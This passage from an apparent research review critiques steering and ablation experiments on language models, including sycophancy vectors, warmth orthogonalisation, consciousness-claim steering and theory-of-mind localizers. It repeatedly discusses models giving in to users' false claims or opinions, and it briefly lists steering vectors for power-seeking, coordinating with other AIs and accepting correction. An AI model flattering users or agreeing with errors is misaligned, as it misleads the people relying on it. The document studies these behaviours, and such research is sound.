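| Add Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Add Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Add random vector (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the three role vectors had 68 per cent of the sycophancy vector's effect on log-odds in Gemma and 98 per cent in Qwen. Yet each was nearly perpendicular to the sycophancy vector, with an absolute cosine below 0.17. In Gemma, the cosines were zero or slightly positive, so any tilt was towards sycophancy, but adding the role vectors reduced it.

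The percentages depend on the measure. When the effect is measured by the change in how often the model chose the matching answer, the roles had 103 per cent of the sycophancy vector's effect in Gemma and only 62 per cent in Qwen, which reverses the order of the two models. Qwen's results are also harder to interpret because random vectors reduced its sycophancy too. At the strength used for the sycophancy vector, they lowered the log-odds by an average of 1.10, more than half of that vector's effect. The evidence from Gemma is better because the effects of all three roles were at least 2.5 standard deviations beyond the random average.

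A role's name does not reliably indicate how its vector affects sycophancy either. Adding the vectors for two more critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen, subtracting them reduced it. Kelkar and colleagues left both roles out of the averages.

An earlier abstract of *Playing Devil's Advocate* called the persona vector "largely independent" of the sycophancy direction and inferred that sycophancy belongs to the model's persona. The later version is more careful, noting that low cosines don't show that the vectors work through different mechanisms. They don't show a shared mechanism either, because one vector might lower the model's assessment of the user's argument and another might weaken its tendency to please the user, and both would lower the same score.

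A closer look at the answers did not support another claim in the earlier abstract, that role vectors, unlike the sycophancy vector, preserved accuracy when the user was right. A keyword scorer had counted some correct answers as hedging, including one that agreed that 2 + 2 = 4. When an AI reviewer regraded the answers, Qwen got all 16 simple facts right with each of the Skeptic, Judge and sycophancy vectors. Sixteen easy questions are too few to rule out a side effect like the one Buchan found, especially since the unsteered model also got them all right.

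### Orthogonalising warmth and sycophancy

If overlapping vectors caused the interference between behaviours, making the vectors perpendicular should remove it. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried this with warmth and sycophancy. They had in mind a therapy chatbot, which should be kind to patients without agreeing to everything they say.

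For warmth, other language models answered 1,000 prompts with replies ranging from very cold to very warm. They were told to keep the factual content and the degree of agreement the same, which should stop a reply from counting as warmer just because it agrees with the user. In 503 sets of replies where the right answer contradicted the user, an AI reviewer found no reply that endorsed the user's false belief. In the test, Llama 2 7B Chat chose between a very warm and a very cold reply.

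| Steering | Chooses sycophantic answer | Chooses warm answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Subtract sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Add warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, ordinary method | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, orthogonalised | 51.5% | 42.0% |
| Both, orthogonalised and parameterised | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered sycophancy by 39 points and warmth by 35, so the cross-effect was about nine-tenths of the target effect. The warmth vector hardly affected sycophancy, but it also raised warmth only from 61.5 to 66 per cent. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 test questions, and with that many the rise in warmth is less than one standard error. The small effect on sycophancy is therefore little evidence that the directions work separately, because the warmth vector may have been too weak to change anything.

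Orthogonalising helped when the researchers steered both traits. Warmth ended at 42 or 43 per cent instead of 30, with no change in sycophancy. But warmth was still almost 20 points lower than in the unsteered model, even though they were trying to raise it.

The way the method works helps explain why the improvement was limited. It describes the activation in new coordinates, one for each steering vector. For example, the steering vectors u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. The activation h = (3, 1) equals 2.25u₁ + 1.25u₂, so its new coordinates are (2.25, 1.25). In these coordinates, the steering vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular.

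Now raise the second coordinate by 1 and convert back:

2.25u₁ + 2.25u₂ = (3.6, 1.8) = h + u₂

The result is the same as adding u₂ directly. The cosine between the vectors has fallen from 0.6 to 0, but the steering applied to the model is unchanged. By the method's own formulas, then, orthogonalising can change ordinary additive steering only if it also changes the step size along each vector. The gain from 30 to 42 per cent must come from different step sizes or an implementation detail.

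Orthogonalising matters more for what Ogasawara and colleagues call parameterised steering, which moves every activation to a chosen position along a direction instead of adding a fixed amount. If two directions overlap, setting the position along the second changes the position along the first. Orthogonalising the directions prevents this, so the positions can be set in any order. Each coordinate can then be set independently, but changing one behaviour may still change the other.

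Their results for other traits show how little a low cosine guarantees. They steered a model's tendency to seek wealth while varying the strength of a second vector, and measured how much the wealth score varied as a result:

| Second trait | Cosine with wealth vector | Interference, ordinary method | Interference, orthogonalised and parameterised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | 0.73 | 0.776 | 0.422 |
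| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.62 | 0.757 | 0.365 |
| Accepting correction | 0.30 | 0.586 | 0.293 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.03 | 0.571 | 0.223 |

The vector for immediate rewards was almost perpendicular to the wealth vector, yet it caused nearly three-quarters as much interference as the power vector. The new method more than halved this interference, although there was almost no overlap to remove. Parameterised steering without orthogonalisation did about as well (0.227 or 0.211, depending on the order), so the improvement came from setting positions instead of adding a fixed amount. The strongest steering in this test was twice the normal range, and some of the interference may have been general damage.

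Ogasawara and colleagues explain the loss of warmth by saying that sycophantic and cold examples stay close together in the activations even after orthogonalisation. This explanation seems to predict the opposite result, since moving away from sycophancy would also move the model away from coldness. They also point out that few of their examples were both warm and not sycophantic. This may be more relevant, because steering pushes the model into a region where they had little data.

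A simpler explanation is that the sycophancy direction affects whether later layers produce a warm or cold reply. A change of coordinates can't remove that effect. To lower sycophancy without changing warmth, researchers would need a vector perpendicular to the warmth readout rather than to the warmth steering vector.

### Factual and opinion sycophancy

Buchan's experiment used questions about taste and the three-way test used false claims, so agreeing with opinions and agreeing with errors may themselves be separate. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested this in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, with double dissociation as its explicit standard.

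In each conversation, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, and the assistant corrects the claim or disagrees. The user then objects with a phrase such as "No, that's not right", and the researchers record whether the model gives in. They computed a difference-in-means vector for each kind of sycophancy and tested both vectors on both kinds. These are the largest changes in the sycophancy rate across the strengths they tried, in percentage points:

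| Model and vector | Factual sycophancy | Opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, factual vector | 68 | 82 |
| Gemma, opinion vector | 64 | 80 |
| Llama, factual vector | 22 | 19 |
| Llama, opinion vector | 11 | 59 |

In Gemma, the factual and opinion sycophancy vectors had a cosine of 0.84 and were interchangeable in steering. The factual vector even changed opinion sycophancy slightly more than the opinion vector did. A probe could still distinguish the two kinds of sycophancy almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but it may have detected only that some conversations were about facts and others about opinions.

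Llama's results are in between. The opinion vector was fairly selective, but the factual vector changed opinion sycophancy almost as much as factual sycophancy. This fails Baez and colleagues' own standard that intervening on one behaviour should leave the other intact. The two vectors had a cosine of −0.11, which on its own would have suggested a much cleaner separation. The conference abstract of *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* describes such representations as "more distinct and causally interfering", which fits these results better than "distinct" alone.

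Still, in the Llama matrix, the factual vector had twice the opinion vector's effect on factual sycophancy, and the opinion vector had three times the factual vector's effect on opinion sycophancy. A single tendency to give in would not easily produce this pattern. The evidence is weaker for factual sycophancy, because the two vectors' effects differ by only 11 points, each of the five trials tested about 100 conversations, and the opinion vector's effect did not closely follow the steering strength.

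Baez and colleagues also showed that the partial separation has some practical use in Llama. With one combined vector, the lowest rates they reached without spoiling the answers were 11 per cent for factual sycophancy and 14 per cent for opinion sycophancy. With the two vectors at separately chosen strengths, they reached 9 and 7 per cent. This is modest evidence that the behaviours are distinct, because adjusting two strengths instead of one should bring some improvement anyway.

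*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports that a small set of attention heads carries a signal that a statement is wrong, both when a model judges a claim by itself and when a user presses it to agree. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent but factual accuracy only from 69 to 70 per cent, which is a single dissociation. When a model agrees with opinions, it uses heads in the same positions, but they write to the residual stream in a direction perpendicular to the one for factual claims. Ablating whole heads could therefore change both factual and opinion sycophancy, even if steering along one of the directions changed only one.

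Since factual and opinion sycophancy are at least partly distinct in Llama-3.1-8B, Buchan's result for matters of taste may not hold for false claims in a closely related model. Buchan's model almost never accepted false claims about established facts, so steering could hardly have reduced that kind of sycophancy.

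## Theory of mind and claims of consciousness: a dissociation tested in one direction

Theory of mind and mind attribution are easy to confuse, as are the different ways of agreeing with or pleasing a user that the sycophancy experiments compared. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want or know and to predict their behaviour from it. Mind attribution is the tendency to say that something has a mind, consciousness or feelings. Someone can be good at working out what a colleague thinks and still find it absurd to say that a car has intentions.

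In 2026 a team at Google made three language models claim far more consciousness than usual and tested whether this made them worse at theory of mind. The team concluded that theory of mind is independent of these claims, and according to Live Science's *Google scientists removed a critical 'consciousness safeguard' from AI models* it was "completely unaffected". However, the team's figures show a clear drop on one of its two theory-of-mind benchmarks. The researchers also didn't test whether impairing theory of mind changes mind attribution.

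### Why the two might go together

Atherton and Cross (2018), in *Seeing More Than Human*, treat anthropomorphism (seeing human qualities in things that aren't human) as theory of mind extended to non-human entities. On this view, someone who sees intentions in a robot is using the same ability they use to understand a colleague. Some brain research supports this view. For example, people who attribute more human states to animals tend to have more grey matter in part of the brain network for theory of mind.

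If theory of mind and attributing minds to things rely on a shared ability, people with weaker theory of mind should attribute minds to fewer things. Norenzayan, Gervais and Trzesniewski (2012) tested this with religion in *Mentalizing Deficits Constrain Belief in a Personal God*, since believers usually think of God as someone with thoughts and wishes. Autistic adolescents expressed less belief in God than a matched group. In three larger samples, people with more autistic traits also believed less, and weaker theory of mind statistically accounted for the link. But *Mentalizing skills do not differentiate believers from non-believers* did not replicate the link with autistic traits in samples from three countries. Dutch people with strong difficulties in theory of mind were no less religious than others.

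Some evidence from autism points the other way. In a survey discussed in *Imagining Others' Minds*, 56 per cent of autistic adults reported personifying objects. The survey's researchers suggested that anthropomorphism may result from difficulties with theory of mind.

Hortensius, Kent and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*, tested directly whether the two are linked. They gave 108 people a questionnaire on how much mind they attribute to animals, nature and technology, and scanned their brains while they watched a short animated film. People with higher scores did not consistently show more activity in the theory-of-mind network. In a second experiment with 311 people, how much viewers anthropomorphised the film's characters predicted how well they understood those characters, but was unrelated to their scores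 on a general test of understanding false beliefs.

These are all correlations across people, so they can't show how changing one capacity would affect the other. With a language model, researchers can change one capacity and measure the effect on the other.

### The consciousness vector

The Google team used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In both versions of the work, from March and July, they removed a direction associated with refusing harmful requests, which they call the safety direction. The July version added an intervention, the consciousness vector, aimed at mind attribution itself.

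They built this vector from 2,472 prompts with responses and kept another 624 for checking. In some responses the model affirms that it is conscious, for instance by saying that there is "something it is like" for it to think through a difficult prompt. In others it denies this. The consciousness vector is the difference-in-means direction between the two groups, scaled to length 1. The team added a multiple of it to the residual stream at one layer, for every token:

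| Model | Layer | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14 | 2.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 14 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 144 |

The strengths differ so much partly because the three models' activations differ in size. To choose a setting, the team first kept only directions that separated affirmations from denials with at least 95 per cent accuracy. The setting also had to raise the model's ratings of its own mind by 2 to 7 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and keep accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, within 4 percentage points of its usual level. The team did not use any theory-of-mind benchmark to choose the setting.

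This procedure guarantees a sizeable rise in the models' claims to be conscious, so that rise is not itself a finding. The procedure does not determine whether the effect spreads to other entities or how it affects theory of mind.

To measure mind attribution, the team asked questions such as "To what extent does a car have free will?", using 15 items from the same questionnaire as Hortensius and colleagues and adding items about chatbots and humans. Five more questions asked the model whether it is conscious, sentient, an agent or a person, and whether it has a soul. They repeated each question 100 times. Averaged over the three models, these are the ratings and how they changed:

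| Rated entity | Before | Safety direction removed | Consciousness vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.2 | +2.6 | +4.8 |
| Chatbots | 2.4 | +2.0 | +4.6 |
| Technology | 1.9 | +1.7 | +4.7 |
| Mountains, oceans, trees etc. | 2.3 | +2.0 | +4.7 |
| Animals | 4.0 | +1.6 | +3.5 |
| Humans | 7.1 | +0.5 | 0.0 |

The models' ratings of their own minds rose from about 2.2 to 4.8 under ablation and to about 7 under steering. Both interventions also raised the ratings for every other non-human category. Winnie Street, one of the researchers, told Live Science that the model's attributions of mind to different things are interconnected, so suppressing one suppresses the others.

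### Ratings that all settle near seven

The ratings for the separate models suggest a less interesting explanation:

| Rated entity | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 4.8 → 7.1 | 0.8 → 7.1 | 0.0 → 6.0 |
| Mountains, oceans, trees etc. | 5.7 → 7.3 | 0.8 → 7.4 | 0.4 → 6.3 |
| Animals | 6.2 → 7.4 | 3.0 → 8.0 | 2.9 → 7.2 |
| Humans | 6.9 → 7.6 | 6.6 → 6.8 | 7.7 → 6.8 |

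Before steering, the ratings range from 0 to almost 8, and afterwards they all lie between 6 and 8. Gemma-2-2B now attributes more mind to technology than to humans, and Gemma-2-9B's rating for humans has gone down. The vector may have pushed the models towards answering "about 7" whatever the question. The ratings for humans would then hardly change on average because they started near 7.

The original questionnaire controls for this with 15 questions about qualities that have nothing to do with minds, such as how lethargic the average camera is. Hortensius and colleagues asked these questions, but the Google team left them out, and all 21 of the team's items about other entities concern minds. If steering also raised the models' ratings of how lethargic cameras are, the vector would be changing how the models use the scale.

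Some evidence counts against this explanation. Steering also made the models more inclined to believe in vampires, witches and ghosts, and those questions offered four answers in words instead of a scale from 0 to 10. A general tendency to say yes could explain that too, but a strong one should also have made the models accept more false statements, and their accuracy on true-or-false questions about the facts of a story barely changed. Such a tendency could still affect questions without a clear answer, which include most questions about consciousness.

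Geoff Keeling, another of the researchers, told Live Science that a model coaxed into a human mindset will unsurprisingly give human-like answers. This may partly explain the results, but the steered models attributed far more mind to technology and chatbots than did the 500 Americans who answered the same questions.

### What happened to theory of mind

The team used two theory-of-mind benchmarks. MoToMQA has 70 true-or-false statements about what characters in short stories think or want, such as "Arthur wanted to help Marta". It also has 70 statements about plain facts in the same stories. HI-ToM has 200 questions about people who move objects between containers and tell each other, sometimes privately, where the objects are. The last column of each row gives the effect of steering, with the 95 per cent confidence interval in brackets:

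| Benchmark | Correct before | Safety direction removed | Consciousness vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA, mental states | 78.6% | −1.4 (−6.0 to +3.2) | −4.3 (−11.4 to +2.8) |
| HI-ToM | 40.5% | +0.2 (−1.8 to +2.1) | −6.8 (−10.1 to −3.5) |
| MoToMQA, facts | 87.6% | +1.4 (−2.4 to +5.3) | −0.5 (−4.8 to +3.9) |
| MMLU | 64.1% | 0.0 (−1.7 to +1.7) | −2.1 (−4.5 to +0.2) |

Removing the safety direction did not significantly change scores on either theory-of-mind test, MoToMQA (p = .539) or HI-ToM (p = .866). The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the intervention had no effect.

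Adding the consciousness vector lowered accuracy on one of these benchmarks, HI-ToM, by 6.8 points (p < .001). The three models together gave 41 fewer right answers out of 600, a drop of about a sixth from the number they had got right before. The team acknowledge this exception in a note under their results, but elsewhere they write that neither intervention had a significant effect on any of the benchmarks. "Completely unaffected" is therefore wrong for steering, the stronger of the two interventions.

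The drop may not be a loss of theory of mind. HI-ToM's stories involve several people and containers, so a model that loses track of events will do badly even if it understands beliefs. One of the questions just asks where the grapes really are. On the other hand, HI-ToM scores fell more than three times as much as MMLU scores. This comparison is a little unfair, because the team chose the steering strength to protect MMLU but not HI-ToM. Scoring the questions about beliefs separately from those about real locations would show which kind the model got worse at.

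The benchmark scores are based on the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers, without any written reasoning. If the models reasoned in writing before answering, they might recover some of the lost accuracy or lose more.

### When no significant change means no change

The results for removing the safety direction seem to support the team's conclusion better, though how much better depends on the benchmark. The interval for HI-ToM excludes a loss of more than about 2 points, which is good evidence that any damage was small. The interval for MoToMQA includes a loss of 6 points, which the experiment could easily miss with only 70 questions, so a non-significant result mostly reflects the small sample. To claim that nothing important changed, the team would need an equivalence test, in which they decide beforehand how large a change matters and show that the true change is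 smaller.

The March version illustrates how unstable such small effects are. The average effects of removing the safety direction, in percentage points with standard errors in brackets, depended on whether the models reasoned before answering:

| Benchmark | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA, mental states | +2.4 (3.7) | −3.3 (3.5) |
| HI-ToM | −4.2 (2.5) | +2.0 (1.9) |
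| SimpleToM | +0.8 (1.6) | +0.3 (0.9) |

The score changes on the first two benchmarks differ in sign between the columns. Individual models also differ from one another, which the averages don't show. With reasoning, Llama-3-8B's score on MoToMQA fell by 8.6 points while Gemma-2-2B's rose by 10, although neither change was significant.

The SimpleToM results are the strongest evidence in either version that removing the safety direction leaves theory of mind intact. The benchmark has 400 questions, including one about what Sarah will do with a can of soup when she can't know there is glass in it. When the model answers without reasoning, the 95 per cent interval for the change in score runs from about −1.4 to +2.1 points. The July version does not report SimpleToM, so the consciousness vector's effect on it is unknown.

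In March the team also corrected their p-values for the number of tests they ran, which made every change in theory of mind look far from significant. Researchers normally do this to avoid claiming effects that aren't there. But when the claim is that there is no effect, the correction makes that claim easier to support, so the uncorrected intervals are more informative here.

### Comparing an accuracy with a rating

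Steering raised the models' ratings of their own minds by almost half the scale and reduced the number of correct answers they gave on HI-ToM by a sixth. The two effects in this dissociation would be hard to compare even with precise measurements, because there is no obvious way to convert rating points into points of accuracy.

The two measures also respond differently to steering. A question like "Are you sentient?" has no answer key, so anything that consistently favours high numbers will raise the rating. Accuracy falls only if steering turns more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. If it turns 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though 60 answers have changed.

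In terms of Sternberg's faint-tone experiment, mind attribution resembles the listener's bias and theory-of-mind accuracy resembles the listener's sensitivity, so it would not be very surprising if one changed without the other. A closer comparison would measure bias in both mind attribution and theory of mind. If the consciousness vector makes a model accept more statements about what characters think or want, true or false alike, then it affects how the model reasons about other minds even if accuracy stays the same. The team could check this with the MoToMQA answers they already have.

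The team could also put both measures on one scale by calculating how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities, since ratings and multiple-choice answers both come from these. They did a similar calculation for survey questions, measuring the distance between the models' answers and people's.

### What the angles add

The team's other argument for independence concerns angles. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In each version of the model they measured the angle between the safety direction and three others:

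- The angle with the consciousness direction grew from 94 to 99 degrees.
- The cosine with a direction for attributing minds to other entities fell by 0.167 (p < .001), which is about 10 degrees for directions that start out nearly perpendicular.
- The cosine with a theory-of-mind direction changed by only 0.001 (p = .956).

The team conclude that safety training taught the model to treat attributing minds like complying with a harmful request, but did not change its theory of mind.

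Simply talking about robots and animals doesn't seem to explain the shift. To test this, the team built a placebo direction from questions about the same subjects, with ordinary attributes in place of mental ones. For example, they asked about a robot's durability instead of its consciousness, and a cheetah's speed instead of its emotions. The placebo direction shifted by +0.036, which was not significant (p = .228), and it differed clearly from the mind-attribution direction.

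The placebo strengthens the result for mind attribution but not for theory of mind. The team built the theory-of-mind direction by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers about characters' mental states from the average for right ones. This direction may mostly reflect whether an answer is correct, like the truth signal T in the sycophancy experiments. If so, its stable angle shows only that instruction tuning didn't turn the correctness direction towards or away from refusal, which is unsurprising. The obvious placebo for theory of mind is a direction built in the same way from the factual statements about the same stories. If the two directions point the same way, the theory-of-mind direction has little to do with minds.

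The p-values are also too small. The team treated the model's 32 layers as 32 independent observations, but each layer adds to the same residual stream, so neighbouring layers tend to give similar angles. In the March version, another control direction, about unrelated subjects and with no mental attributes, shifted by +0.117 (p = .007), so directions that have nothing to do with minds or safety can shift this much. Instruction tuning also involves much more than safety training, so comparing the model before and after tuning can't isolate the effect of safety training.

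Most importantly, these are angles between directions, and two networks with the same angles can behave entirely differently. The team had a theory-of-mind direction and could have ablated it, but used it only to measure angles.

### The missing reverse test

With the third row still empty, the effect matrix looks like this:

| Intervention | Model's rating of its own mind | MoToMQA, mental states | HI-ToM |
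|---|---|---|---|
| Remove safety direction | +2.6 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| Add consciousness vector | +4.8 | −4.3 | −6.8 |
| Ablate theory-of-mind direction | not tested | not tested | not tested |

This is at best a single dissociation. Ratings of consciousness may be easier to change than theory-of-mind accuracy, just as Lashley's rats began failing the complex maze before the simple one. The first two rows can't rule this out, because both interventions change ratings more readily than accuracy.

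The empty row is also the one the research on humans is about. Norenzayan and colleagues proposed that weak theory of mind reduces belief in minds such as God's. The Google team instead raised mind attribution and looked for damage to theory of mind. The first two rows would look the same even if mind attribution depended entirely on theory of mind, because making a model more willing to attribute minds needn't damage its ability to understand them.

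To complete the double dissociation test, researchers would first ablate a theory-of-mind direction and confirm that theory-of-mind accuracy falls by more than the 4 to 7 point drop seen with the consciousness vector. Otherwise, stable mind-attribution ratings would show only that the ablation was too weak. Accuracy on the factual statements should stay high, or the ablation may have removed the model's ability to distinguish correct answers. Researchers would then measure mind attribution, including responses to the control questions about lethargic cameras.

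Llama-3-8B is the best of the three models for this test, because most of its ratings start near the middle of the scale. Gemma-2-9B rated itself 0.00 on four of the five questions about its own mind, so ablation could not lower those ratings.

Each of the ideas about humans predicts a different result. If mind attribution is an extension of theory of mind, as Atherton and Cross propose, the ratings should fall along with accuracy. If the two are separate, the ratings should not change, which would complete the double dissociation, though we would still need to explain the drop on HI-ToM. If anthropomorphism comes from difficulties with theory of mind, the ratings should rise.

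The experiment looks feasible. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers trained probes on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B to read what a character believes and, separately, what is actually true. Steering along the probes' directions changed performance on theory-of-mind tasks, including some the probes were not trained on. Other researchers have lowered theory-of-mind scores by ablating selected units.

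Researchers would also have to check that the direction is specific to minds. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind*, Sahin found attention heads that track when a character's belief no longer matches reality. The same heads mattered in stories about an out-of-date photograph, which involved nobody's beliefs. Ablating them would lower scores on false-belief stories by damaging a general ability to compare an old record with the present. If the ratings of consciousness then stayed the same, that would show only that they don't depend on this ability. Adding photograph stories to the benchmarks would reveal the problem, because accuracy on them would also fall.

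## Theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning: an ablation that impaired both

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, impaired theory of mind in 20 language models to see what else would change, which the Google team never did. They measured the effect on pragmatic reasoning rather than mind attribution, and they predicted the opposite kind of result. If theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning share part of their computation, an ablation aimed at theory of mind should lower scores on both, and it did. It is much less clear how much of the drop came from impaired reasoning about minds.

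Pragmatic reasoning is working out what a speaker means when the words alone don't settle it. A guest who says "It's cold in here" may be asking the host to close the window. *At the heart of human communication* traces the link with theory of mind to the philosopher Paul Grice, who distinguished a sentence's conventional meaning from what a speaker intends to communicate by saying it. If a speaker's meaning is an intention, understanding it seems to be a special case of inferring mental states, and some theorists have called pragmatics a submodule of theory of mind.

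Bosco, Tirassa and Gabbatore (2018), in *Why Pragmatics and Theory of Mind Do Not (Completely) Overlap*, accept that pragmatic ability and theory of mind correlate in some studies but deny that pragmatics is a component of theory of mind. Some pragmatic inferences may not require thinking about the speaker. *Individual Differences in Indirect Speech Act Processing Found Outside the Language Network* gives the example of "I've eaten breakfast", which people take to mean breakfast today, and suggests that people may also understand "It's cold in here" without thinking about the speaker. The two abilities could also overlap in part. *Pragmatics partially segregated from Theory of Mind* points out that researchers can realistically test only for partial separation, because to show complete separation they would have to exclude every possible overlap.

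### Scores that rise together

Tsvilodub and colleagues first compared the scores of 48 models on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatic ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other (r = 0.68). Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatic scores better than scores on two tests of general language ability did.

This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because larger models are better at both. The analysis adjusted for size, but only in three bands. The lowest band went up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), so models with half a billion and 7 billion counted as the same size.

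### Finding units with matched stories

The ablation used a functional localizer, a method borrowed from brain imaging. In the original method, people lie in a scanner and read stories about someone with a false belief, along with matched stories about an outdated photograph or sign. Researchers look for brain regions that are more active during the belief stories. The matching is meant to cancel out what the two kinds of story share, such as reading and memory.

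Here is a pair from the new experiment, in paraphrase:

- **Belief story:** Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and goes for a run. While he is out, Mia puts them in a drawer. Where will Tom look first?
- **Control story:** A bus now leaves an hour later than it used to, but old printed timetables are still around. Does the printed timetable give an earlier or a later time?

Both questions are about out-of-date information, but only the first is about what someone thinks.

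GPT-5 wrote 1,400 such stories in four sets, modelled on stories from brain-imaging studies. The first set contrasts false beliefs and desires with outdated records, plain descriptions and mechanical causes. The second describes economic games, with questions about either what a player believes or how much money a player ends up with. The third contrasts knowingly harming someone with accidentally harming oneself, and the fourth contrasts ironic and deceitful remarks with literal and meaningless ones.

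The procedure for each model was as follows:

1. Record the activity of every unit just before the model answers. A unit here is one entry of the activation at the output of one layer.
2. Compare each unit's activity on the two kinds of story with a t-test, which divides the difference between the averages by a measure of how much the values vary.
3. Select the units with a significant difference, up to 1 per cent of all units. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 1,310 out of 131,072.
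4. Set the selected units to zero and run the theory-of-mind, pragmatic and language tests again.

They used only theory-of-mind and pragmatic datasets on which the intact model scored above chance, which reduces the risk of floor effects.

Like a probe, a localizer can pick out units that the model doesn't use to answer, so only the ablation can show that they matter. For example, the units it picked out using stories about moral choices responded very reliably to new stories of the same kind, but ablating them did no more harm than ablating control units.

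As a control, Tsvilodub and colleagues zeroed the same number of "least active" units. The name is a little misleading, because these are the units whose activity differed least between the two kinds of story. They can include units that are highly active during both kinds, and zeroing those could do a lot of damage. Zeroing an entry of the residual stream also erases everything earlier layers added to it, whatever its purpose. A stricter control would use units with the same average activity as those selected for the main ablation.

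### Six predictions

Tsvilodub and colleagues made six predictions. These are the results across all 20 models and all eight ways of selecting units, with 95 per cent credible intervals in brackets. A positive number means a larger drop in accuracy, or a larger difference in the predicted direction.

| Prediction | Estimate | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation lowers theory-of-mind scores | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | Yes |
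| It lowers them more than the control ablation does | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | Yes |
| Ablation lowers pragmatic scores | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | Yes |
| It lowers them more than the control ablation does | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | Yes |
| Ablation does not lower general language scores | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | Yes, in that the interval includes zero |
| It lowers pragmatic scores more than language scores | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41) | No |

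The estimates come from a beta regression, a method for outcomes between 0 and 1, such as accuracies, so they are not percentage points. Tsvilodub and colleagues don't name the scale, but the software they used works in log-odds by default. On that scale, a drop of 0.25 would take a model from 70 per cent to 64.5 per cent, and a drop of 0.30 would take it to 63.4 per cent.

Most of that drop also occurs in the control condition. Subtracting the excess from the full drop leaves 0.19 for theory of mind and 0.23 for pragmatics, so zeroing the control units did about three-quarters as much damage as zeroing the selected units. For a model that starts at 70 per cent, the damage specific to the selected units lowers either ability by only about one and a half percentage points.

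The experiment can't exclude a substantial loss of general language ability, because the interval for the language effect goes up to 0.35, which is more than the estimated drop in pragmatic scores. The interval is wide partly because there were only two language tests, compared with about 20 of the others per model. Comparing each ablated model with its intact version on the same dataset, which the regression does not do, might narrow the interval. The estimated effect on language is almost half the effect on pragmatics, and because the sixth prediction failed, the two effects may not differ.

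### Which stories found the units that mattered

The overall figures are essentially averages over the eight ways of selecting units, which gave very different results. "Strict" means scoring each unit by its lowest t-value across all pairs of story types instead of pooling the stories.

| Stories used to select units | Theory of mind: excess over control | Pragmatics: excess over control | General language: total drop |
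|---|---|---|---|
| Economic games | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Beliefs and desires | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Beliefs and desires, strict | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| All four sets | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Beliefs, desires, irony and deceit, strict | −0.04 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Irony and deceit | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Irony and deceit, strict | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| Moral choices | −0.11 | −0.08 | 0.08 |

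Without the economic games, the average excess over control falls to about 0.01 for both abilities. The games are also the only stories for which ablating the selected units credibly lowered general language scores. The games localizer is well matched in that it compares two questions about the same story, but in the published example the control question is answered with a sum of money and the belief question with a clause. Some of the units it selected may therefore have been helping to produce a particular type of answer.

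The stories about beliefs and desires provide better evidence. In a model that starts at 70 per cent, ablating the units selected with these stories lowers scores on both abilities by about 5 or 6 points more than ablating the control units does. But the estimated drop in language scores is still about half as large as the other two, and its interval runs from −0.10 to 0.50. The three selections that did the most specific damage to theory of mind and pragmatics also produced the three largest drops in language scores.

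The irony and deceit stories should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, but zeroing the units found with them did no more damage than zeroing control units. With the strict method, zeroing the control units did credibly more damage to pragmatic scores. Tsvilodub and colleagues call the lack of an effect puzzling. One possible explanation is that the localizer may have picked out units that were about to produce the words "ironic" and "deceitful". They asked the model whether a remark was literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless, and the right answer was always "ironic" or "deceitful" for target stories and never for control stories. The units were concentrated in the last layers, which would fit this explanation.

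### Earlier localizers found less

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, had already tried a theory-of-mind localizer on ten models, using ten belief stories and ten photograph stories. They zeroed the top 1 per cent of units and compared the damage with the damage from zeroing random units. They found specialised theory-of-mind units in only four of the ten models. Their language localizer worked in every model they tested, and zeroing 0.125 per cent of units was enough to cause a clear drop in performance.

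Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute their stronger result to having many more stories. They also tested on many datasets, while AlKhamissi and colleagues used only one, about objects that people move while others are away. The control also changed, and because the newer experiment had no random ablation, it is hard to say how much better its localizer is.

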